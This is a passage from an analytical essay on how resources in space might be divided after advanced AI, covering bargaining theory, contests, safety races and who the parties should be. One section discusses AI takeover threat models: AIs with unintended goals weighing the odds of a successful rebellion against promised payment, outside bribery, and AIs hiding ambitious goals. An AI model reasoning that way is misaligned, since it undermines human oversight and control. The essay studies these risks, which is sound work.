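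Under an equal-shares rule, A keeps its weapon and could still use it to demand more, but A gains nothing from having it unless A is willing to break or block the agreement. Under division by power, the agreement itself gives A a larger share for having the weapon.

Some threats protect agreements. *AI 2040* recommends a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could destroy each other's AI data centres, to stop anyone from racing ahead in secret. If countries would attack only in response to cheating, those that keep the agreement have nothing to fear. In practice, though, a country could also use the same weapons to demand a larger share.

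### Spending on power before the division

The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how a division can waste resources without any threats. Suppose A and B spend a and b on power, and each then gets a share of 100 units in proportion to what it spent. A ends up with

100a / (a + b) − a

If A spends a and B spends b, an extra unit of spending adds 100b/(a + b)² to A's share. A stops when that gain falls to 1, the size of the extra unit, and B does the same, so each spends 25. They split the resources evenly, as they could have done without spending anything, and together they have used up half of the total value. With ten parties, each spends 9 units to get 10.

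People in experiments spend even more. The economist Roman Sheremeta reviewed 30 contest experiments in 2013 and found that participants typically spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. Here that would mean spending 43 units to get 50.

Bargaining avoids the losses from a fight but not the resources spent preparing for one. The more destructive a fight would be, though, the less the parties gain from preparing. If a fight would waste 30 of 100 units, power determines only who would get the other 70, and under the Nash solution the parties split equally the 30 they save by not fighting. Each then spends 17.5 units on power, instead of the 25 it would spend if a fight wasted nothing.

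Some spending on power has other benefits. A data centre that strengthens a country's position can also help to cure diseases, whereas a weapon that shoots down other countries' rockets has fewer uses. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate that a system of orbiting interceptors would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. Even the highest figure averages $80 billion a year, about a quarter of 1% of American output. If space were divided by power, such a system could repay its cost without ever being fired, because its existence would worsen every rival's disagreement point.

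These estimates assume that rivals launch only from today's fixed sites, so a rival with mobile launchers might defeat the system. Gentler methods look less rewarding. According to Stone and colleagues, a first mover that occupied useful orbits and the best sites on the Moon could make a comparable presence in space only 5 to 7% more expensive for later arrivals.

Waste could continue after the parties leave Earth. Forethought warns that if settlers may keep whatever they can grab and defend, they might waste resources on sending more and faster probes. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%. Ignoring the expansion of space, the faster probe would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years sooner, which is a small gain unless someone else is racing for the same galaxy, when it could be decisive.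 Forethought is unsure how much of the universe's value this competition could consume. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a whole launch would take six hours of sunlight, so the waste might be small if the probes are light, but competitors would have reason to send heavier ones.

### Racing at the expense of safety

During the AI transition, parties could sacrifice safety, which is more important than money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that compete to build advanced AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands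 for enmity.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back only if s is at most Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

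Enmity could come from hatred or ideology, but the division of resources can have the same effect. If the winner gets 75 units and the loser 25, losing is worth a third as much as winning, so e is two thirds. With a lead of 0.2, the model gives:

| Winner's and loser's shares | e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 75/25 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 60/40 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 40% |
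| 50/50 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages are not reliable forecasts, since the model assumes that all safety work slows a team down and that teams care only about their shares. The direction of the effect is more believable, because a team with less to lose by coming second has less reason to cut corners. But the team must trust the winner's promise to share, and a winner who could take everything could also break that promise.

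Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much the teams know about each other's capabilities. This is a problem for *AI 2040*, which calls for AI research to be public and for dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. In their model, shrinking the lead without reducing enmity between teams makes the race less safe. The plan avoids this only if governments enforce the delay, so that a company can't win by being careless.

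The AI Futures Project's Space Governance Plan warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine shares of the future, they will spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic of the plan's tradable tickets replied that the plan creates a similar incentive, because wealth on Earth would buy galaxies. People who expect their position to become permanent might take reckless bets or oppose safety measures that delay their gains.

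Under *AI 2040*, countries would also decide by majority vote whether an AI training practice is unsafe, with each vote weighted by the country's "bargaining clout". Another critic objects that agreements normally restrict the use of brute force, and that countries would hesitate to sign one that only kept the strong well informed. A weighted vote also gives each country a reason to acquire more clout before the next vote.

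Improving the position of whoever comes second can reduce the pressure. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests protecting national sovereignty after advanced AI arrives, so that other countries feel less need to build it first. In the race model, this lowers e without requiring equal shares. A country that expected to keep its territory and government would have less to fear from losing, although one with linear values would still want the galaxies.

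### Whether other rules invite manipulation

Rewarding contribution could produce the same race if being first counts as the contribution. Judges could reward safety work instead, but disasters that didn't happen would be hard to measure, and companies would have reason to spend money on looking safe. A company could also raise its measured contribution by getting rid of a rival. In the earlier example with two interchangeable labs and one supplier, a lab that sabotaged the other would triple its own Shapley value without doing anything useful.

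Dividing by headcount gives people a reason to inflate the count. In 1975 Nigeria's government threw out the 1973 census, after states whose federal funding and political weight depended on population had reported implausible growth. People who can copy themselves could increase their share without misreporting their numbers.

Giving one share to everyone alive on a day before the announcement would prevent people from gaining shares by having children or copying themselves, though people born later would depend on others for a share. The same solution wouldn't work for dividing by power. If the parties proposed using their relative strength in 2020, a party that has since become stronger would reject those terms, and the argument from stability supports using its present strength instead.

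Some historical evidence suggests that changing the rule can stop a race. In 1889 the American government opened land in Oklahoma that it had taken from Native nations, and let settlers claim plots on a first-come basis. About 50,000 people rushed in, and some hid on the land beforehand to get the best plots. In 1901 the government allotted about 13,000 more plots by lottery. More than 160,000 people entered, but getting to the land faster no longer helped. The government could enforce both rules because it was much stronger than any settler. When the parties are rival superpowers, there may be no authority that much stronger than they are.

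Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence about threats. Researchers could let AI systems negotiate with the ability to make binding commitments, then compare how often they make threats and carry them out when the division follows their fallbacks and when it doesn't. A rule that ignores threats would look much worse if it led to more attacks by parties who felt cheated. The best evidence about races would be how AI companies behave after signing a binding agreement to share their profits. If they slow down or spend more on safety, expected shares are part of what drives the race. If nothing changes, they are probably racing for some other reason, such as prestige or fear of what a rival would do with the technology, and a fairer division of galaxies would do little to slow them.

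## Whether cautious and easily satisfied parties lose out

A party's share can depend on its tastes as well as its power. In the example with the curved edge, the Nash solution gives B only a third of the resources because each extra unit benefits B less than the one before. Such a party prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, which economists call risk aversion. A party that wants only a little has a similar utility curve, but it may lose nothing by getting a small share.

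### Why caution costs a bargainer

The economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent, as long as the possible agreements involve no risk. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that the same result holds in many other models, including Rubinstein's model of alternating offers.

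An older idea from the economist Frederik Zeuthen helps to explain why. Suppose A and B are about to split 100 units equally, and each considers holding out for one more unit at the risk of ending up with nothing. A values every unit equally, so it would accept up to a 2% chance of a breakdown. B, with its square-root utility, would accept only 1%, and therefore has more reason to give way. They become equally willing to take the risk, at about 1.5%, under the Nash solution, which gives A two thirds and B one third.

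Caution reduces B's share by less when a breakdown would do B less harm. If A could secure 60 units without a deal and B could secure 10, B would get 23.6 units if its utility were the square root of the units it received, compared with 25 if it valued every unit equally.

Caution can reduce a party's share much more when the outcome of disagreement is uncertain. In an example from *Embedded Nash Bargaining* (Lippman and McCardle, 2012), two people are in court over $1 million. Without a settlement, one of them would get $405,000 on average, but has a 40% chance of getting only $100,000. If this person is very cautious and the opponent can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the case settles for about $112,000. A cautious country could likewise accept far less than it would win on average in a race for space.

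The theorem applies to a party that is more cautious about every gamble. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that it can fail if the party is more cautious about nearly all gambles but less afraid of a breakdown. Suppose B values every unit equally up to half of the resources and wants nothing beyond that. B would refuse any gamble that risked its half for more, but the Nash solution still gives it 50%, the same share it would get if it wanted everything. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* also finds cases where risk aversion raises a bargainer's payoff, even though neither party has private information.

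### When caution earns better terms

Caution can help a party in bargaining, rather than hurt it, when signing an agreement is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied deals that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A more cautious party needs better terms before it will sign such a deal.

Suppose A and B could each secure 25 units alone, or join a project that produces 100 units but has a 30% chance of leaving both with nothing. If both value each additional unit as much as the last, they agree to split the 100 units evenly. If B has square-root utility instead, it won't accept less than 51 units, and the Nash solution gives it 57.6. If the project were certain to succeed, B would get only 48.1.

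A treaty that required B to disarm could be like the risky project, because B would be worse off than before if A cheated. B's caution would then help it get a larger share. Reliable enforcement would remove this bargaining advantage, but B would still be better off because it could count on receiving its share. If refusing the treaty meant entering a race that B might lose, caution would again make B more willing to accept less.

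Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, tested both effects in three experiments. They measured people's caution with choices such as $5 for certain or a gamble that paid either $16 or $4. They then paired more cautious people with less cautious ones and had each pair divide the tickets in a lottery. Someone who got 60% of the tickets had a 60% chance of a large prize and otherwise received a small one. Failing to agree paid more than the small prize in one version, so an agreement could turn out worse than disagreement, and less than the small prize in the other.

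As the theory predicts, the more cautious people got better terms in the version where agreement was riskier, but the effects were small. In an earlier experiment that Roth describes, one player could win $20 and the other $5. The Nash solution gives each player half of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth. But when the $5 player knew about the $20 prize, many pairs gave the $5 player 80% of the tickets, which made both players' expected winnings $4. Ideas about fairness seem to have affected these bargains more than caution did, although people might be more cautious with more than a few dollars at stake.

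A later experiment also suggests that taking on risk need not weaken a bargainer. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), pairs negotiated a fixed payment for one player, while the other received the rest of an uncertain total. The players who bore the risk negotiated compensation for it.

### A party that needs only 1%

Now suppose that 1% of the resources would satisfy B completely. If disagreement would leave both parties with nothing, the Nash solution gives B that 1% and A the other 99%. B then has everything it wants, whereas the cautious B who got a third of the resources reaches only 58% of its maximum utility.

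If the easily satisfied B already controls 30% of the universe, no deal can make it better off. It could keep 1%, give A the other 29% for nothing, and be just as satisfied. The Nash formula doesn't rank these deals because B's gain is always zero, but efficiency requires B to give A what it doesn't need. B has no selfish reason to do so, though, and it might leave 29% of the universe unused if it even slightly dislikes A's plans.

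The Nash solution depends only on how parties choose between gambles, so caution and contentment affect a party's share in the same way. Suppose B believes that two galaxies of flourishing people are twice as good as one, but dislikes gambling so much that its choices follow the square-root curve. It gets a third of the resources, while a bolder party with the same moral beliefs would get half. By its own moral standards, B does a third less good than it could have done if it were bolder, whereas a party that is truly satisfied with 1% of the resources loses nothing by getting a third instead of half.

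### When a small share is a real loss

B might be wrong about what will satisfy it. If it signs a permanent deal for 1% and later finds that it needs 2%, it may have no way to get the rest. It could guard against this by asking for 5%, which would reduce A's share by only another four percentage points.

B's values might also change as it gets richer or thinks more. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought point out that the timing of a bargain matters for people who have a few urgent needs and a weaker desire for everything else. Suppose a comfortable life is worth 100 to B and takes almost no resources, while owning the rest of the universe would add 1. If B would be destitute without a deal, the Nash solution gives B a comfortable life and A nearly everything else. If B is already comfortable when the talks begin, it gets half the universe. People who bargain while poor could therefore permanently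 give up resources they would want once rich.

Resources also provide security. A party with 1% of the universe may be unable to stop a neighbour with 99% from taking that 1%. B could keep its extra 29% for defence, or exchange it for a guarantee that A can't later break.

A could also threaten to leave B with nothing. The Nash solution would still give B its full 1%, because satisfying B takes so little from A. But B's share falls to zero if A can threaten something 100 times as bad for B as full satisfaction is good, assuming that A's fallback is still zero and B values each part of its 1% equally. This is because avoiding the threat is worth more to B than getting what it wants.

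### Pretending to want more

Under the Nash solution, a cautious B could raise its share from a third to a half by convincing A that B values every unit equally. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when an arbitrator uses the Nash solution to divide a single good and can't check the parties' stated preferences, each party does best by claiming to value every unit equally. If both do so, they split the good equally.

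A party that needs only 1% gains less from lying, since it could use another 49% only as insurance or protection. But if many such parties exaggerated, much of the universe could end up with people who had no use for it. A could test B's claim by offering it a gamble, because someone with linear values would prefer a 51% chance of everything to a guaranteed half. The test works only if the gamble is real, so A would have to risk ending up with nothing.

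The best lie depends on how the parties bargain. Under the egalitarian solution, B would claim to get little satisfaction from each unit, since it would then need more units to gain as much as the other party. Martin Osborne modelled a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in, and found that a bargainer may want to look more cautious than it is.

### What different values have to trade

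Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should aim to satisfy values that need few resources, because doing so leaves almost as much for everyone else. For example, people who want a pleasant human civilisation could have the whole Milky Way, while people who want as much happiness as possible could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get almost the best future they could imagine, and by Ord's figures the first would use only one galaxy in 20 billion.

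Parties with linear values usually have less to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who each value the worship of a different deity. If each has 50 units, neither can gain without the other losing, because no act of worship serves both deities. Claudia, who cares about the environment, might have more to trade with either of them.

Two parties can both gain by using resources in a way that serves both sets of values. For example, if one party wants blissful beings and another wants wise ones, they could create beings who are both. If each party has 50 units of resources, pooling them benefits both only if each party values a unit spent this way more than half as much as a unit spent on its own favourite use. If both value it 90% as much, each goes from 50 to 90 units of value, but at 40% each falls to 40. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that two linear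 views will often find such a good compromise, since the best use of resources on each view may be very specific. The parties could still trade if, say, one cared more about nearby galaxies or wanted its resources sooner.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds a similar pattern in a model of civilisations that cooperate without being able to communicate. These civilisations gain more from cooperating when returns to resources diminish faster.

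### Training AI systems to accept less

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources. The aim is to make rebellion unattractive even if an AI ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. An AI with linear values and an even chance of taking over would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill would instead aim for an AI whose utility from w dollars is

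u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which has almost levelled off by $500. Suppose this AI sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it. Cooperation is better for the AI if

0.51 × u(payment) > 0.5

and about $394 is enough. As a continuing wage, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

The $394 is the least the AI would accept, but the Nash solution would give it more because humans would lose so little by giving up extra dollars. If the two sides were dividing the world's current assets of about $500 trillion, and humans had an even chance of winning a fight, the AI would get about $3,200. This is an extreme case of the rule that caution reduces a bargainer's share.

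Outsiders would find it hard to bribe such an AI. If it thought a rival had only a 50% chance of paying, it would still prefer the $394 to an offer of the whole universe. But no payment would work if the AI were more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid. Too much caution is also dangerous, because an AI might choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over working for a 51% chance of $394.

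Researchers have had some success in training this kind of caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave as they would if given a written description of a risk-averse character. In one test, a model had an imaginary $70,000 and chose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, losing everything if the gamble failed. A model with the intended caution would choose the smaller but likelier gain.

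Two Gemma models learned to choose about as cautiously as they did when the description was in the prompt, while two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best-trained versions of the Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original kind of question. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in close cases, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Nobody can safely test whether the models would remain this cautious if they had a real opportunity to take over the world.

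Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AIs any harmless things they want that are easy to provide, such as high scores on their tasks, as long as developers don't catch them misbehaving. This could backfire if an AI also has ambitious goals, because those goals would influence its behavior more once its easily satisfied wants were met. Such an AI would have reason to hide its ambitions, whereas parties in ordinary bargaining gain by exaggerating theirs. The essay reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked what it wanted, mostly denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Redwood Research is unsure how far to believe these answers.

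### What the views of just shares imply

People who think shares should follow power can accept both outcomes, a third for the cautious B and 1% for the easily satisfied one, because each B prefers its deal to no deal. They could also accept paying an AI 10 cents a day. Someone who wants to reward contribution would ignore how cautious or easily satisfied each party is. If B did 30% of the work, it earned 30%, even if it needs only 1%. Similarly, if an AI can deserve anything, it would deserve more than the minimum it was trained to accept. Thornley and MacAskill themselves suggest paying AIs far more than necessary, partly because the AIs' interests may matter morally.

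Starting from a lottery raises the cautious B's share from a third to about 37%. The easily satisfied B still ends up with 1% if the winner of the draw would keep everything.

People who believe in equal claims would give B half in either case and let it decide what to do with the part it doesn't need. This protects B if it has misjudged its needs or later changes its mind. An equal split could also leave resources idle, so a secure 1% with a right to claim more later might be better. Under Scanlon's test, the cautious B has a stronger complaint than the contented B, because A's greater willingness to risk a breakdown is a poor reason for giving A twice as much as B.

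## Who the parties should be

So far A and B have each been a single party, but the number of parties also affects the shares, even when nobody becomes stronger or weaker. With a disagreement point of (60, 10), A gets 75 of the 100 units. Suppose A splits into two halves that could each secure 30 units alone, and any deal needs the consent of both halves and B. The Nash solution then divides the surplus of 30 equally among the three parties, so the halves get 80 units between them and B gets 20. If A stays whole and B splits into ten parties instead, A's share falls to 62.7.

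### Merging and splitting

The game theorist John Harsanyi described a similar effect in 1977, known as the joint-bargaining paradox. Three people with equal standing divide a resource, and nothing happens unless all three agree, so each gets a third. If two of them merge and count as one party, equal in standing to the third person, each party gets half. The partners now have a quarter each, less than they would have had separately, and the outsider has gained what they lost.

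The economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues explained in 2004 that the partners have reduced their two "rights to talk" to one. Their own bargaining rule doesn't remove the paradox. It is a weighted Nash solution, described by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, that raises each person's gain to the power 1/c, where c is the number of people in that person's group. With two partners and an outsider, the rule maximises

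x₁^(1/2) × x₂^(1/2) × x₃

which again gives the partners a quarter each. Bergantiños and colleagues proved that five other theories of bargaining between groups lead to the same rule. They think the paradox matters less when people can't leave their groups, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gases. Fixed membership does remove the temptation to leave, but people in large groups still get less.

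Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derived a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α, where α is zero or any positive number. In Harsanyi's example, the shares in per cent are:

| α | Each partner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 |
| ½ | 29.3 | 41.4 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |

Groups gain by splitting when α is below 1 and by merging when it is above 1. Neither makes a difference when α is exactly 1, because a group's power is then proportional to its membership.

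*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) reaches the same equal division through a bargaining procedure. Each group chooses one of its members at random to draft a proposal, and the chance that the others vote on a group's proposal is proportional to the group's size. Joining a group therefore doesn't change a person's chance of making the proposal that is voted on. Vidal-Puga (2012) showed that this removes the paradox in all convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one.

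Weighting groups by their number of members rewards them for recruiting. Suppose two people must both agree to a project, so each gets half. One of them then teams up with a third person who contributes nothing and whose consent nobody needs. The pair gets two thirds under Vidal-Puga's formula.

The paradox also depends on everyone being able to block the agreement. People who are easy to replace gain by merging, like the authors in the earlier example, whose union raised their share from about 10% to 50%. Small countries are probably in that position, because the United States and China could settle most of space without any one of them. They would do better to negotiate as a bloc.

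### Nations

Existing space law treats nations as the parties. The Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system to be the common heritage of mankind. It calls on its members to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that contributed to exploration, but it doesn't say how much weight to give each. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

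The Artemis Accords have been more popular. The United States and seven other countries signed these non-binding principles in 2020, and more than 50 countries had signed by 2025, but China and Russia had not. The accords affirm that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory, which could allow a company to keep what it mines. Governments seem readier to accept rules that let miners keep their output than rules that make them share it, although signing a non-binding document also commits them to little.

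Rawls made peoples the parties in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives who don't know the size, territory or strength of the people they represent. He thought they would agree to respect human rights, treat each other as equals, and help societies that are too poor to maintain decent institutions, but not to equalise wealth. In one of his examples, two countries start out equally rich, then one industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Rawls saw no reason to tax the first for the benefit of the second.

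This argument works for wealth that a people has chosen to build up. Nobody built the galaxies, so they are more like the natural resources that the philosopher Charles Beitz discussed in 1979. Beitz argued that representatives who didn't know whether their own country had oil or good soil would insist on sharing such resources.

If nations do share equally, people don't. The table divides Ord's 20 billion galaxies among the 193 members of the United Nations, and compares this with two galaxies per person:

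| | Equal national shares | Per Indian or Icelander | Shares by population | Per Indian or Icelander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (1.45 billion people) | 104 million | 0.07 | 2.9 billion | 2 |
| Iceland (390,000 people) | 104 million | 266 | 780,000 | 2 |

Equal national shares would give each Icelander about 3,700 times as much as each Indian. They would also reward countries for breaking up. If India's 28 states became separate members, their combined share would rise from 0.5% to 12.7%. In 1944, the Soviet Union asked for a seat in the planned United Nations for each of its 16 republics and ended up with three. A compromise with α at ½ would give India 61 times as much as Iceland, but an Icelander would still get 61 times as much as an Indian.

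Population might not matter at all if nobody agreed on weights in advance. Sethi and Yoo (2024) model treaty negotiations in *Group bargaining* and find that a group's total share doesn't depend on its size. The share rises with the fraction of members who must approve the deal, and it falls if the group leaves the negotiating to a few delegates, because the other members will then accept less. The American requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty, an example from the University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, could therefore increase the country's share. The model also predicts a more equal division within a group when more of its members have to approve.

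### Weighing nations by clout

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make the important decisions. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory, and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as observers who don't really vote.

The critic of *AI 2040* who objected to weighting countries' votes by bargaining power gives an example from the scenario. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two countries' leaders shout and threaten until they reach a deal. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes, which is meant to produce results that the balance of power alone would not. The critic thinks the plan has no such procedure because a rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable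 to China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

A defender of the plan replied that making research public and letting each side destroy the other's data centres would be an improvement even without a voting rule, and invited anyone to propose a better structure. That is a reasonable defence of a first step towards safety, but it is less persuasive for a permanent division of space. Countries could revise a bad decision about training, but they might never recover galaxies they had given away.

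### When an autocracy holds the share

Giving a share to a state also gives power to whoever controls the state. In 2026 one critic of the plan objected that an enforceable deal with China could let a dictator do anything to as many as 10⁵² future people. At two galaxies per person, China's government would receive 2.8 billion galaxies for its 1.4 billion people. The problem applies beyond China, since 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024 according to the V-Dem Institute, which counts India as an autocracy.

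The critic conceded that a dictator might not use the resources for anything harmful, and knew of no clearly safer alternative. Excluding autocracies would leave China with no reason to sign. In the plan's epilogue, individuals hold the tickets, so the objection applies only if governments can seize the tickets or tell people how to use them. But Astral Codex Ten expects that some countries might give AI systems their national values and have them bargain with other countries' AIs. People in such a country could own galaxies on paper but have little influence over them.

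One reply is to guarantee a right to leave. That right would be hard to use in deep space. The nearest other large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so someone born under a bad government might have nowhere to go. Scattering each country's holdings among those of other countries would help, as would allowing digital people to transmit themselves elsewhere. The right would also be stronger if people took their share of the resources with them, because a ruler would then lose something each time someone left. But the right still wouldn't protect people whose rulers had designed them never to want to leave.

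Minimum protections don't require anyone to move. Forethought's proposed guardians, which would travel on every probe, could stop a government from torturing its own people as well as from attacking its neighbours. Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. It acknowledges that guardians that did so would not prevent suffering within a galaxy. An autocracy's subjects would need protection most once nobody else could reach them.

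Another safeguard is to avoid making early deals permanent. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new forms of global governance explicitly temporary. An autocracy might become freer before it agreed to anything permanent, but a democracy could also become an autocracy during the delay.

### Firms

A company may have better technology than most countries, but it is harder to say whom it represents. Shareholders choose the directors at most companies, and about half of the world's people own almost nothing. Even shareholders may have little influence. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of the votes. Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. That makes the company less dependent on investors, but the public can't vote the trustees out.

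*AI 2040* warns that if companies keep racing and manage to control their AI, a tiny group or even one person could command the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. If that person's company counted as a party, one individual would have the same standing as a country.

The East India Company is a discouraging precedent. It ruled much of India on behalf of shareholders in Britain and kept collecting taxes through the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed millions. Parliament gradually brought the company under control and took over its territory in 1858. A government would find it harder to do the same to a company that had already settled another star system.

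Counting firms equally would be pointless, because one firm can register a thousand subsidiaries. An agreement could still pay companies to build ships and run settlements without giving them a claim of their own.

### Individuals

Making individuals the parties avoids the problem of Indians and Icelanders, and it means nobody gains or loses when countries merge or split. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law scholar Peter Salib object that dividing resources among everyone creates too many owners. Anyone who wanted to use a resource would have to negotiate with all of its owners, and a few could hold out for a high price. Goldstein and Salib would prefer medium-sized bundles, even if whoever arrived first got them. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads but don't dominate world markets today.

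Their objection is strong for a mine with a million owners, but weaker when each person gets two galaxies, with about 200 billion stars, because a settler could do a great deal without asking anyone else. Trade can move galaxies to people who will use them better, but the first owners keep the proceeds, much as Rockefeller died very rich even though his company had lost its dominance.

Copying is a more serious problem. *Liberalism Forever* warns that AI voters who reproduce easily could break democratic institutions, and they could break a system of shares in the same way. A digital mind that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber everyone now alive after 33 days. If each copy had a full claim, humanity's share would then be below half. Humans can't reproduce nearly that fast. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* said that some people were already having very large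 numbers of children, but even a hundred children would bring a family only 200 galaxies.

Counting all copies as one person, as the critic of tradable tickets suggests, works well when the copies are first made. It becomes harder to defend as their experiences diverge. After a thousand years on separate planets, they might disagree about everything and would still share one claim. They would be in the position of the partners in Harsanyi's example, without having chosen to merge.

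Another option is to require anyone who creates a person to give that person part of their own share. Copying would then never increase a family's total. If someone started with two galaxies and their family doubled in number 33 times, each descendant would have about 23 stars, and after five more doublings each would have less than one. The rule therefore needs a minimum endowment, below which nobody may create another copy. It would also need to cover companies that create digital minds, since a company could otherwise run a billion of them without giving them anything.

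### Communities with shared values

The parties could also be groups of people who want similar things from the universe, such as members of a religion or people who want as much happiness as possible. Most of the gains from trade in space come from differences in values, and those differences rarely follow national borders. Someone in Brazil who wants to leave galaxies untouched may have more in common with someone in Japan than with most Brazilians.

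It is much less clear who would speak for such a community. The Catholic Church has a pope, but in a 2024 Pew survey 83% of American Catholics wanted the Church to allow contraception. Sunni Islam has no comparable leader. Many people would also belong to several communities, so each person's share would have to be divided among those communities to avoid counting anyone more than once.

Counting communities equally would encourage people to leave them. Suppose that two communities have three members each and that everyone must agree to a deal. Each community gets half, so each person gets a sixth. If one member leaves and bargains alone, there are three parties, and the leaver gets a third. The two remaining members of that community still get a sixth each, while the members of the other community drop to a ninth each.

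Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, study this kind of choice using a version of the Shapley value for groups. They prove that if a group's members decide one at a time whether to stay or leave, and each considers only the immediate gain, they eventually reach a point where nobody wants to switch. In the example, the first community's members stop only when it has dissolved, which leaves them with a quarter each and the other community's members with a twelfth each. If the second community dissolves too, everyone is back to a sixth.

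Weighting communities by membership removes this reason to leave. Individuals could pledge their claims to a community and take them back if they disagreed with its leaders, so a split would divide the community's resources in proportion to the number of people on each side. But members could not take back a galaxy the community had already filled with something permanent, so they would need a say before it did anything irreversible.

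### Letting nations negotiate for individuals

These choices can be combined, because the people who negotiate an agreement don't have to be the ones who benefit from it. In an American class action, a few lawyers negotiate for thousands of plaintiffs, a judge reviews the settlement, and plaintiffs can usually opt out and sue on their own. Similarly, nations could negotiate the terms while individuals held the claims. This would use governments' ability to make and enforce treaties without giving an Icelander a larger claim than an Indian.

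The negotiators might put their own interests first. A commenter on *AI 2040* argued that any plan that spreads power widely has a nearly identical alternative that concentrates power in the governments and companies carrying it out, and that those governments and companies would always prefer the alternative. Similarly, delegation in Sethi and Yoo's model makes the division within a group less equal. A high threshold for ratification would help, but only in countries where people can vote freely.

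Goldstein and Salib sketch another combination, a hierarchy of federations in which the broadest level imposes the fewest rules. A universal level could protect property and prevent torture, and communities could settle everything else. This would accommodate people who want to live by strict rules, as long as the universal level could enforce the right to leave.

### What each view needs

People who think shares should follow power need to include as parties everyone who could block or overturn a deal, which today means mainly a few states and might later include companies or AI systems. The example of A splitting in two shows that they also need a rule for dividing the surplus that doesn't depend on how many negotiators each side sends. Giving A and B fixed bargaining weights, however many pieces each splits into, would do this.

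Rewarding contribution requires tracing the work to the people who did it. A company is a convenient party, but giving the company a share rewards its shareholders, who may have contributed less than its engineers or the people who wrote its training data.

If people are to have equal standing, the parties should be individuals, unless one agrees with Rawls that peoples are what matter between countries. With individuals as the parties, states can act as their agents, and communities with shared values can pool the claims of willing members. A lottery can use individuals or communities as entrants, but it needs a fixed list of them, and any copies must split the original's chance of winning.

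For most of these purposes, individual claims with national negotiators seem the most workable choice. This arrangement would need a register of people that closed before anyone announced the division, an endowment rule for people created later, and independent inspectors to confirm that governments hadn't taken over their citizens' claims. Compiling the register would be a large job. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and at two galaxies each, their claims would cover 1.7 billion galaxies.

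## What happens to those who have no power

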